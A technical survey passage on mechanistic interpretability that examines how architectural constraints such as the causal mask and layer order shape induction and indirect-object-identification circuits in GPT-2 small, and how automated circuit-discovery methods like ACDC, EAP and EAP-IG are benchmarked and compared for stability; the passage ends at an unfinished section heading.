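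A weaker version of the mistaken constraint does hold. Without position encodings, the standard mechanism needs at least three layers. A first-layer head's scores then depend only on the tokens, so swapping the tokens at positions 1 and 2 leaves its output at position 4 unchanged. Because its output doesn't depend on the order of earlier tokens, it can't be a previous-token head. That head must be in the second layer or later, and the head that does the matching must come after it. Three layers are enough, according to *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), which constructs such a model by hand. The first layer recovers the positions, the second finds the previous token and the third does the matching. The construction assumes a slightly stricter mask, under which a position can't attend to itself.

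The leak also weakens the case against pointer arithmetic. Once a first-layer head has written positions into the stream, the second and third layers can carry out that algorithm too. A two-layer model has too few layers for this version, so the 2021 study's exclusion of pointer arithmetic is safer for its own models than for deeper ones with the same position mechanism.

Most current open models use rotary position embeddings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens rather than on their absolute positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) shows that the attention weights still depend on absolute position, because the model divides each exponentiated score by the sum over all visible positions, and this sum has more terms later in the text.

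The researchers removed the causal mask from three trained models to measure how much of the leakage disappeared. Over the first five positions, they attribute 80% of the leakage to the mask in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. The effect is small after about 25 tokens. These shares are approximate because removing the mask also changes the activations, and the calculation assumes that the mask's contribution and the rest are additive. No single component produces the mask's share, so a search for a responsible head would fail.

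The rest of the leakage comes through the residual stream, and Ruscio and colleagues trace it to the first position. Many heads put a large share of their attention there, but this position can't collect a summary of the text because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. When every text begins with the same start token, the vector at that position is identical for every input. The researchers also tried to identify a text's topic from the positions that received the most attention, and did no better than chance.

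### Circuits with more parts than the template

Architectural facts can settle the general form of a mechanism and still leave several possible circuits. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained three-layer models with one head per layer on the induction task. The circuit's two heads can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and all three pairs respect layer order. Which circuit formed depended on the initial weights, in ways that were hard to predict. For example, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a component of the competing circuit in layers 2 and 3 to be strong at initialization.

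The same study looked at two-hop induction, in which the model must do two lookups in a row. Given "kite string ... blue kite ... blue", it should go from "blue" to "kite" and from "kite" to "string". The researchers trained two five-layer models without MLPs, again with one head per layer, and described the trained weights as a combination of 1,428 elementary operations, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token with one that an earlier head had retrieved. An algorithm then removed operations one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, until any further removal would have pushed the damage past a set limit.

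The standard mechanism for this task has four units: one that attends to the previous token, two that match tokens and one that reads out the answer. The algorithm recovered all four in both models, along with helper units that aren't part of that mechanism.

| What remained of the model | Accuracy, first model | Accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| All 1,428 operations | 95.3% | 90.6% |
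| Recovered circuit | 92.2% (7 units) | 84.4% (5 units) |
| The four expected units | 59.4% | 71.9% |

Restricting the search to 1,428 operations did not lower accuracy, as the second row shows. Restricting the circuit to the four expected units, which removes the helpers, lowered it by about 33 percentage points in the first model and 12.5 in the second, although the study's main text says that the helpers improve accuracy marginally. A researcher who accepted only circuits that fit the template would have rejected the better explanation of both models. The search returned one circuit per model, so it's unclear whether other helpers could have done the same job.

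Musat and colleagues point out that a method treating each attention head as a single unit would miss this structure. In the second model, the only helper shares a head with an expected matching unit, so a search over whole heads would keep that head and reveal nothing unusual. In the first model, two of the three helpers also share heads with expected units. The third is alone in the layer 2 head, so a search over heads could reveal that this head matters, but it would still miss the other two helpers.

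## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: tracing paths by hand

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification and work out by hand which heads produce the answer. A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left.

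"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 indirect object identification prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### What the causal mask rules out

The prompt has 15 tokens, including the special token that starts every text. "Mary" is at position 3, the first "John" at 5, "went" at 6, the second "John" at 11 and the final "to" at 15. If every position could attend to all 15, there would be 225 attention links. The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, which leaves 1 + 2 + ... + 15 = 120 links.

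The second "John" is at position 11, so no activation at positions 1 to 10, in any layer, can depend on the repetition. This rules out an otherwise natural explanation, in which the model marks "Mary" as the unrepeated name at that name's own position and the final position attends to the mark.

The mask still allows two other explanations. A head at the final position could itself compare the two occurrences of "John", or a head at the second "John" could detect the repetition and a head in a later layer could carry the result to the final position. Choosing between them takes an experiment.

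### Path patching

Activation patching can't show whether a head affected the answer directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It measures the part of a sender head's effect on a chosen receiver, such as the logits or a later head's query, that doesn't pass through any other head.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three different names, and store the activations.
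2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version. Hold every other head at its original output, recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded value and letting everything after it run normally. The change in the logit difference is the effect of that path.

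Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each step, the architecture had already narrowed the possible senders to between 72 and 144 of the prompt's 2,160 combinations of head and position. A sender must be in an earlier layer than the receiver, and it must be at the position where the receiver reads its input, because only attention moves information between positions.

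| Receiver | Position of the sender | Senders the architecture allows | Main senders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | final "to" | 144 | 5 |
| Queries of the name movers | final "to" | 120 | 4 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 96 | 4 |
| Keys of the induction heads | "went" | 72 | 2 |

### From the answer back to the names

Three of the five heads in the first row are name movers: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) These three heads attend from the final position to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. The other two, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

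Something must cause the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The key at "Mary" depends only on the first three tokens, so it can't encode the repetition of "John". Path patching to the queries identified four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). These heads attend from the final position to the second "John", and their output at the final position makes the name movers attend less to "John".

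That output contains two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. To separate them, the researchers patched in outputs from prompts with one or both signals altered. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is the same for the name signal, or 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore had more than twice the effect.

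The position signal comes from heads at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", using information that the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 wrote there. This is the standard induction mechanism, but the circuit uses its output to signal that "John" has occurred before, rather than to predict that "went" comes next. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. This favours the explanation that the model detects the repetition at the second "John".

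Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the heads encode the position. Lengthening the start of the prompt barely changed the logit difference, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions. GPT-2 small adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so its architecture doesn't rule out pointer arithmetic.

### Size and scores

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and uses 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. It includes a few weaker duplicate-token and induction heads, and eight backup heads. The researchers tested the circuit in three ways. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over three-name prompts.

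- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it recovered 87%.
- **Completeness.** If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them with similar scores. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a targeted search found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09.
- **Minimality.** For every head, they found a set of other heads to remove such that also removing this head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

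A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads and negative name movers, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. It would have been the better choice on faithfulness and size alone. The architecture allows both circuits. The completeness test counted against the smaller one, although the targeted search in that test found similarly large gaps for both.

The count of 26 leaves out the MLPs, which stayed active throughout these tests. Removing every MLP after the first layer turned the logit difference negative, so the heads can't do the task alone.

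### When removing a head changes little

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads compensated, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers. A researcher relying on this ablation would have excluded the three heads that contribute most to the answer.

Because of layer order, "backup" can't mean the same thing for all eight heads. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before name mover 10.0, so removing the name movers can't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. If their effect on the answer grows, the cause must be in later MLPs or in layer normalisation.

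Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They compared a layer's direct effect, holding everything else fixed, to its total effect, which includes the response of later layers. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from MLPs lowering the leading token's logit less than they normally do.

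Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They also saw the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, so these heads may be less like spares than like heads that copy a name whenever no earlier head has.

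A small ablation effect is thus a poor reason to exclude a component. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests heads in other models that have the attention pattern of a name mover. In one model, ablating these heads raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and the paper concludes that they accompany the behaviour without causing it. That may be right, but ablation alone can't establish it, as the small effect of removing GPT-2 small's name movers shows.

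Newer models may be harder to trace this way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions.

### Layer normalisation as a hidden link

Before each attention layer and MLP reads the residual stream, and again before the logits, GPT-2 small normalises it. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by a scale S, which measures how large the remaining values are. Leaving out constant terms, the last step is

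logits = U(c₁ + c₂ + ... + cₙ) / S

where each c is one component's contribution with its mean removed. S depends on all the contributions together, so removing one component rescales all the others. As McGrath and colleagues point out for a similar form of normalisation, contributions to the logits add up only if the scale is held fixed.

Rushing and Nanda derive how much this matters. If S′ is the scale after ablation and d is the head's direct effect on the correct logit, removing that effect changes the logit by

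(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

They could isolate this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The heads and MLP in that layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads, and any self-repair must come from it. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

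Circuit graphs usually show heads and MLPs but not the normalisation between them. They should have no edge from 9.9 to 9.0, because neither head can read the other's output. But removing 9.9 can still change how much 9.0 affects the answer, because it changes the normalisation scale. Holding the scale fixed during an ablation removes this effect, whereas the original path patching recomputed the scale.

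### Later tests of the circuit

The 87% score depends heavily on how the test is run. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues specified a circuit of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did.

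Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still match the model poorly on many prompts.

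uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst matches on ordinary prompts for the task. They measured the KL divergence between the two outputs, which is zero when the model and the circuit give every token the same probability. Over a million pairs of prompts and replacement prompts, it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. This is a stricter test than comparing two names, and the replacement prompts could also mention different objects and places, which may account for some of the gap.

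*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also found that the object matters. The study tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. The circuit reproduced more than 99% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. On a separate test set, adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with little loss of correct choices. In 107 of the 137 errors newly reproduced on that set, the extended circuit switched to the correct name when the researchers replaced the information it read from the object word with information from "snack".

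Zhang and colleagues also found that some of the missing heads change the keys at the correct name. Restoring those keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had focused on the queries because they expected these keys to contain little task-specific information. The mask keeps information about the repetition out of the key at "Mary", but the key can still affect how strongly the name movers attend there.

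Sometimes the test of a circuit leaks the correct answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the second mention of "John". Both names now occur twice, so the simple algorithm discards both. The full model still gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", by 2.12, but the circuit's margin was larger, at 2.72. With a third "Mary", the margin was 1.23 for the model and 3.17 for the circuit.

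The circuit did better because the test keeps the duplicate-token and induction heads active only at the second "John", so the circuit can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. Choosing that position requires knowing which name is wrong, and the full model isn't given that information. Nainani and colleagues found new circuits for these prompts that reused all the original heads and added connections from other positions.

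### Prompt families

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method splits a head's attention score for a token into contributions from earlier components along particular directions, then removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to that token. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters according to which name came first in the prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these clusters prompt families.

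Head 9.9 appears in both families but receives different signals in each. If the prompt begins "When John and Mary", several heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses this mark. If "Mary" comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In that case, no head can mark "Mary" as the first item in a pair, because the causal mask prevents anything at that position from depending on whether another name follows. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

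A single circuit for the whole task averages over this difference. Miller and colleagues had already found that the original circuit consistently scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first. The grouping also depends on the model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by prompt wording instead.

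## Automated search over a transformer's graph

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit by hand and decided at each step which heads to test next. Automated methods perform the same kind of intervention on every connection in the model, or estimate its effect. The researcher supplies prompts, a measure of performance and a graph of the connections. The graph comes from the architecture, so a mistake about the architecture affects everything the search finds.

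### The edges that layer order allows

In GPT-2 small, the possible senders are the token embedding (the vector that enters the first layer), 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head reads the residual stream three times, to form its queries, keys and values, and the graph has a separate edge for each. A head in layer l, counting from 0, can read the embedding plus 12 heads and one MLP from each earlier layer, for a total of 1 + 13l senders. An MLP can also read the 12 heads in its own layer, and the output reads every sender.

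| Receivers | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 heads × 3 inputs × 870 senders, summed over the layers | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 13 × (1 + 2 + ... + 12) | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 + 144 + 12 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the same total. It also reports 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B, which follows from the same calculation with 16 layers of 32 heads. That count includes separate key and value inputs for every head, although groups of four heads share keys and values in this model. Merging the shared inputs would leave 195,865 edges, so a correct description of a model can still produce graphs of very different sizes.

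If every component in GPT-2 small could feed every other, the graph would have 69,421 edges. Layer order removes 53% of them. The remaining 32,491 edges still allow 2^32,491 subgraphs, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

The count holds only if a layer's heads run before its MLP. Pythia runs the two in parallel, so the 144 edges from heads to the MLP in their own layer don't exist, and a Pythia model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,347 edges. The missing edges are less than half a percent of the total but 14% of the edges into MLPs.

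If a researcher reuses the GPT-2 graph for Pythia, the search may not reject the false edges. Attribution patching, described below, multiplies a change at the sender by a gradient at the receiver. Both can be computed even if the two components aren't connected, so a false edge can get a high score. The opposite mistake, using the parallel graph for GPT-2 small, excludes 144 real edges before the search begins.

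### Deleting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced the ACDC algorithm (Automated Circuit DisCovery), which starts with the whole graph and removes as much of it as it can.

1. The researcher chooses prompts with corrupted counterparts, a measure of how far the output has moved, and a threshold.
2. Starting at the output, ACDC takes each edge into the current component and replaces the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
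3. If the output moves by less than the threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.
4. ACDC then moves to the next component back and repeats the test until it reaches the embedding.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this order as reverse topological, meaning ACDC reaches a component only after processing everything that reads from it. If ACDC has removed every edge out of a component, nothing the component computes can reach the output, so ACDC removes the edges into it too.

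In its first tests, ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand. It is slow because it has to run the model for every edge it tests, and its result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose two components, a and b, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component outputs a + b, capped at 1. If ACDC tests a first, it deletes a, because b alone keeps the output at 1. Corrupting b then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a instead.

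Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They find that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, so the search tends to miss the redundancy behind self-repair. They therefore search in both directions. Noising, the usual direction, reveals every input of an AND gate (one that needs all its inputs) but only one input of an OR gate. Denoising can reveal both a and b, because restoring either one changes the output.

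Comparing the noising and denoising circuits shows how each edge contributes. An edge only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, an edge only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and an edge in both contributes independently. This comparison works only if the two circuits are about the same size, since a larger noising circuit will contain extra edges that look like parts of AND gates.

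### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate tests with an estimate based on gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (u_corrupt − u_clean) · ∂L/∂v

L measures performance, and the gradient shows how L responds to small changes in v's input on the clean prompt. If the corrupted prompt changes the sender's output by (−2, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3), the score is −1, so corrupting this edge should lower L by about 1. One run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges.

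The estimate is exact only if L responds linearly. In the example with a and b, their sum on the clean prompt is 2, well above the limit of 1. A small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and EAP misses both components. Chen and colleagues also conclude that linear estimates in general miss all of an OR gate's edges, whereas ACDC finds some.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Each component scores −0.5, and the two scores add up to the true effect of −1. In a real model, the gradient is computed at only a few points, and the result depends on the path chosen. One variant interpolates between the token embeddings of the two prompts, and another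 between the activations inside the model.

The researcher still has to turn the scores into a circuit. The simplest way is to keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. Another is to start at the output and repeatedly add a strong edge whose receiver is already in the circuit, which guarantees that every edge has a path to the output. Neither method accounts for how edges interact. Wu and Barez point out that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects.

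### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning optimizes all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the clean value it passes on, with the corrupted value making up the rest. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks. The loss penalizes both divergence from the full model's output and every edge that remains open. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

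The penalty is a soft preference for small circuits, since an edge stays open if closing it would do enough damage. But it favors dropping either a or b, because one of them is enough. Chen and colleagues found that learned masks, like ACDC, recover only part of an OR gate.

*IBCircuit* (2026) describes a related method that limits how much information passes through the mask. The method came closer than ACDC to the published circuit for indirect object identification, but not to the one for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. Agreement with a published circuit is a weak test because the earlier searches might have missed parts of the mechanism.

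### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a public benchmark with four language models and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

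where m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f itself, so higher counts as better.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results, including entries from three teams. The CMD scores below include Nikankin and colleagues' entry, which discards edges whose scores change sign when the training data are resampled.

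| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, colours | Llama-3.1, easy science | Llama-3.1, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Sign filter | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not reported | not reported |

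Integrated gradients helped greatly on the names task in Qwen but not on the science questions, where plain EAP did as well or better. The sign filter is a hard constraint based on a statistical regularity. It did well on the names task, but its circuits for Llama were much worse than EAP's on the colour questions. Its circuits for Gemma scored 0.07 on the same questions, so the small training set of 110 questions can't fully explain the poor Llama result.

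CMD's average over circuit sizes gives most weight to large circuits. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's behavior with fewer than 1% of the edges, and matched it perfectly from 1% up, would have a CMD below 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 edges, more than a person can easily interpret, so a good CMD is little evidence about the quality of circuits small enough to read.

CPR has a different weakness. It is higher for circuits that favor the correct answer more strongly than the model does, so CMD is the better guide to how the model works. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the best CPR was 2.43, from an entry that averaged the scores of four methods. On average, its circuits preferred the correct name more than twice as strongly as the model did. The same entry has a CMD of 0.03, but CMD measures the average distance of faithfulness from 1, which would be at least 1.43 for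 these circuits. The two scores must therefore come from different selections of edges.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares JunTaLearner with an existing method, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. The paper's circuits consist of whole components, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. CMD averages 0.24 for JunTaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot.

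ACDC is hard to compare with other methods because it returns a set of edges whose size isn't fixed in advance. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on the names task in GPT-2 small and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the published circuit. EAP took 66 seconds and found nine of the heads. ACDC took 55 minutes and found two, but the researchers had reduced its edges to a fixed number of components, which they consider a limitation of the test rather than of the search.

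Another method in that comparison, contextual decomposition, produced a circuit that recovered at least 89% of the behaviour on both tests. Of its top 15 components, 12 were MLPs and none was a head in the published circuit. The published circuit lists only heads, so a method that ranks MLPs highly will look wrong when judged against it, whether or not the model relies on those MLPs.

### Models with a known circuit

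InterpBench uses models trained to implement a known circuit, so it doesn't rely on published circuits. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. On these models, ACDC, which tests edges directly, does better than EAP-IG, which estimates their effects, with a median AUROC of 0.959 compared to 0.910.

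Models with known circuits can also be used to train a network to find circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's edges, on such models and then uses it to rank the edges of a new model. The best of 14 configurations had a median AUROC of 0.902 on 16 held-out cases. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the best configuration was chosen using the same cases. Without the connections that let information pass through the graph, the median fell to 0.825, so the way the edges connect helps identify a circuit.

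Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. They give its median as 0.950 in one version of the paper's abstract and 0.858 in another, so it's unclear whether the adapted method beats EAP-IG.

Learning from other models adds the assumption that the new model's circuit resembles those in the training set. This is a soft preference while the method only ranks edges, but it becomes a hard constraint once the researcher discards every edge below a cut-off. The assumption is reasonable for models of the same kind as the training models, but much riskier for a language model that learned its circuits from text.

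### How much the result depends on the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examines the stability of EAP and EAP-IG. The researchers first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so an edge's importance varies even without approximation. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

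They then resampled the prompts 100 times and ran the whole search on each sample. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with this index would share about 72. The circuits were more stable, with an index of about 0.8, when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new datasets for the same task.

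The circuits from resampled data also disagreed with the model on 44% of inputs on average. Circuits this inaccurate are poor explanations, so their differences are better evidence that the search is unreliable than that many good explanations exist.

The circuit found can also depend on the search settings. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG found a 28-edge circuit in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. With a different replacement value, and with scores combined by median instead of sum, it found a 10-edge circuit. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they disagreed with the model almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs, so a researcher who had tried only one setting would have had no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

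Seth and colleagues report much higher stability, with Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 for EAP-IG in six models. They compared whole components instead of edges, and their circuits were large, with 371 of 528 components kept in Llama-3.2-1B. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. It also warns that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of it may come from small samples or the approximation. The distinction matters for hard constraints because more data can reduce noise but can't distinguish between equivalent circuits.

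### Keeping token positions apart

The graph of 32,491 edges doesn't distinguish token positions, so an edge in the circuit is there at every position. The graph therefore loses the information in the causal mask. For example, it can't show that the second "John" comes too late to affect the vector at "Mary".

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives each component a separate node at every position and adds edges for attention between positions. To score such an edge, the method replaces the key or value at one earlier position (or the query at the current one) with its corrupted version and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change by the gradient, as in EAP.

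For the 15-token prompt in the previous section, this graph contains 15 copies of the original edges, or 487,365, plus the edges between positions. The causal mask now constrains the graph by removing every edge from a later position to an earlier one.

Ignoring positions can distort an edge's score in two ways. Scores of 100 at one position and −100 at another sum to zero, so the edge looks useless. An edge that scores 2 at a single position also ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, although the first edge has the larger maximum effect. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the names task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. Preventing the second problem changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

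On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction arises because the study counts each edge in an ordinary circuit once for every position. The position-aware circuits are still more precise, since they specify the positions where each edge matters.

Prompts of different lengths are also a problem, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which is a set of labels such as "subject", to divide the prompts into spans, and they combine scores within each span. A language model can write the schema, with results comparable to those from schemas written by people. The method assumes that an edge plays the same role throughout a span and across prompts, which is a weaker assumption than that the edge matters everywhere. The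 architecture doesn't guarantee that the role stays the same, so a badly drawn span could bring back the cancellation that the method is meant to avoid.

### More than one circuit for a task

Most searches average each edge's score over a dataset and return a single circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the examples in a dataset rely on more than one mechanism. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of addition problems and an entity-binding task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges.

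| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scored as well as or better than the specialised circuits on their own tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

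The same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether a circuit from one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in seven. Those seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer could also mean that one version needs everything the other needs, plus something more.

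The researchers allowed for random variation in the test prompts, but the variance study suggests that the discovery prompts matter too, so some of the failures might come from the search. Differences in the edges are even weaker evidence. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for the seven pairs and about 0.55 for the rest, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can share a mechanism.

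Rai and colleagues' method does not assume that a model uses one mechanism per task. It groups prompts with similar edge scores and then searches for a separate circuit for each group. It needs no labels for the different versions of a task, but the scores for a single prompt are noisy, so some groups may reflect noise. The researchers therefore treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether each group's circuit works less well on prompts from the other groups.

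Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. Averaging scores over a dataset normally removes some of their noise, and EAP-IG does badly without this averaging. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit for the whole names task recovered about 65% of the model's performance, but circuits of the same size for single prompts recovered less than 50% on average. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B to beat a random selection.

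Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original prompt when the prompt's own circuit failed, so they generated several candidates and kept the best. On multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. Much of the apparent need for large circuits thus came from the search method. It would have been a mistake to exclude small circuits based on the first result, which might suggest that the model uses a quarter of its connections to answer one question.

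### Circuits with a mathematical guarantee

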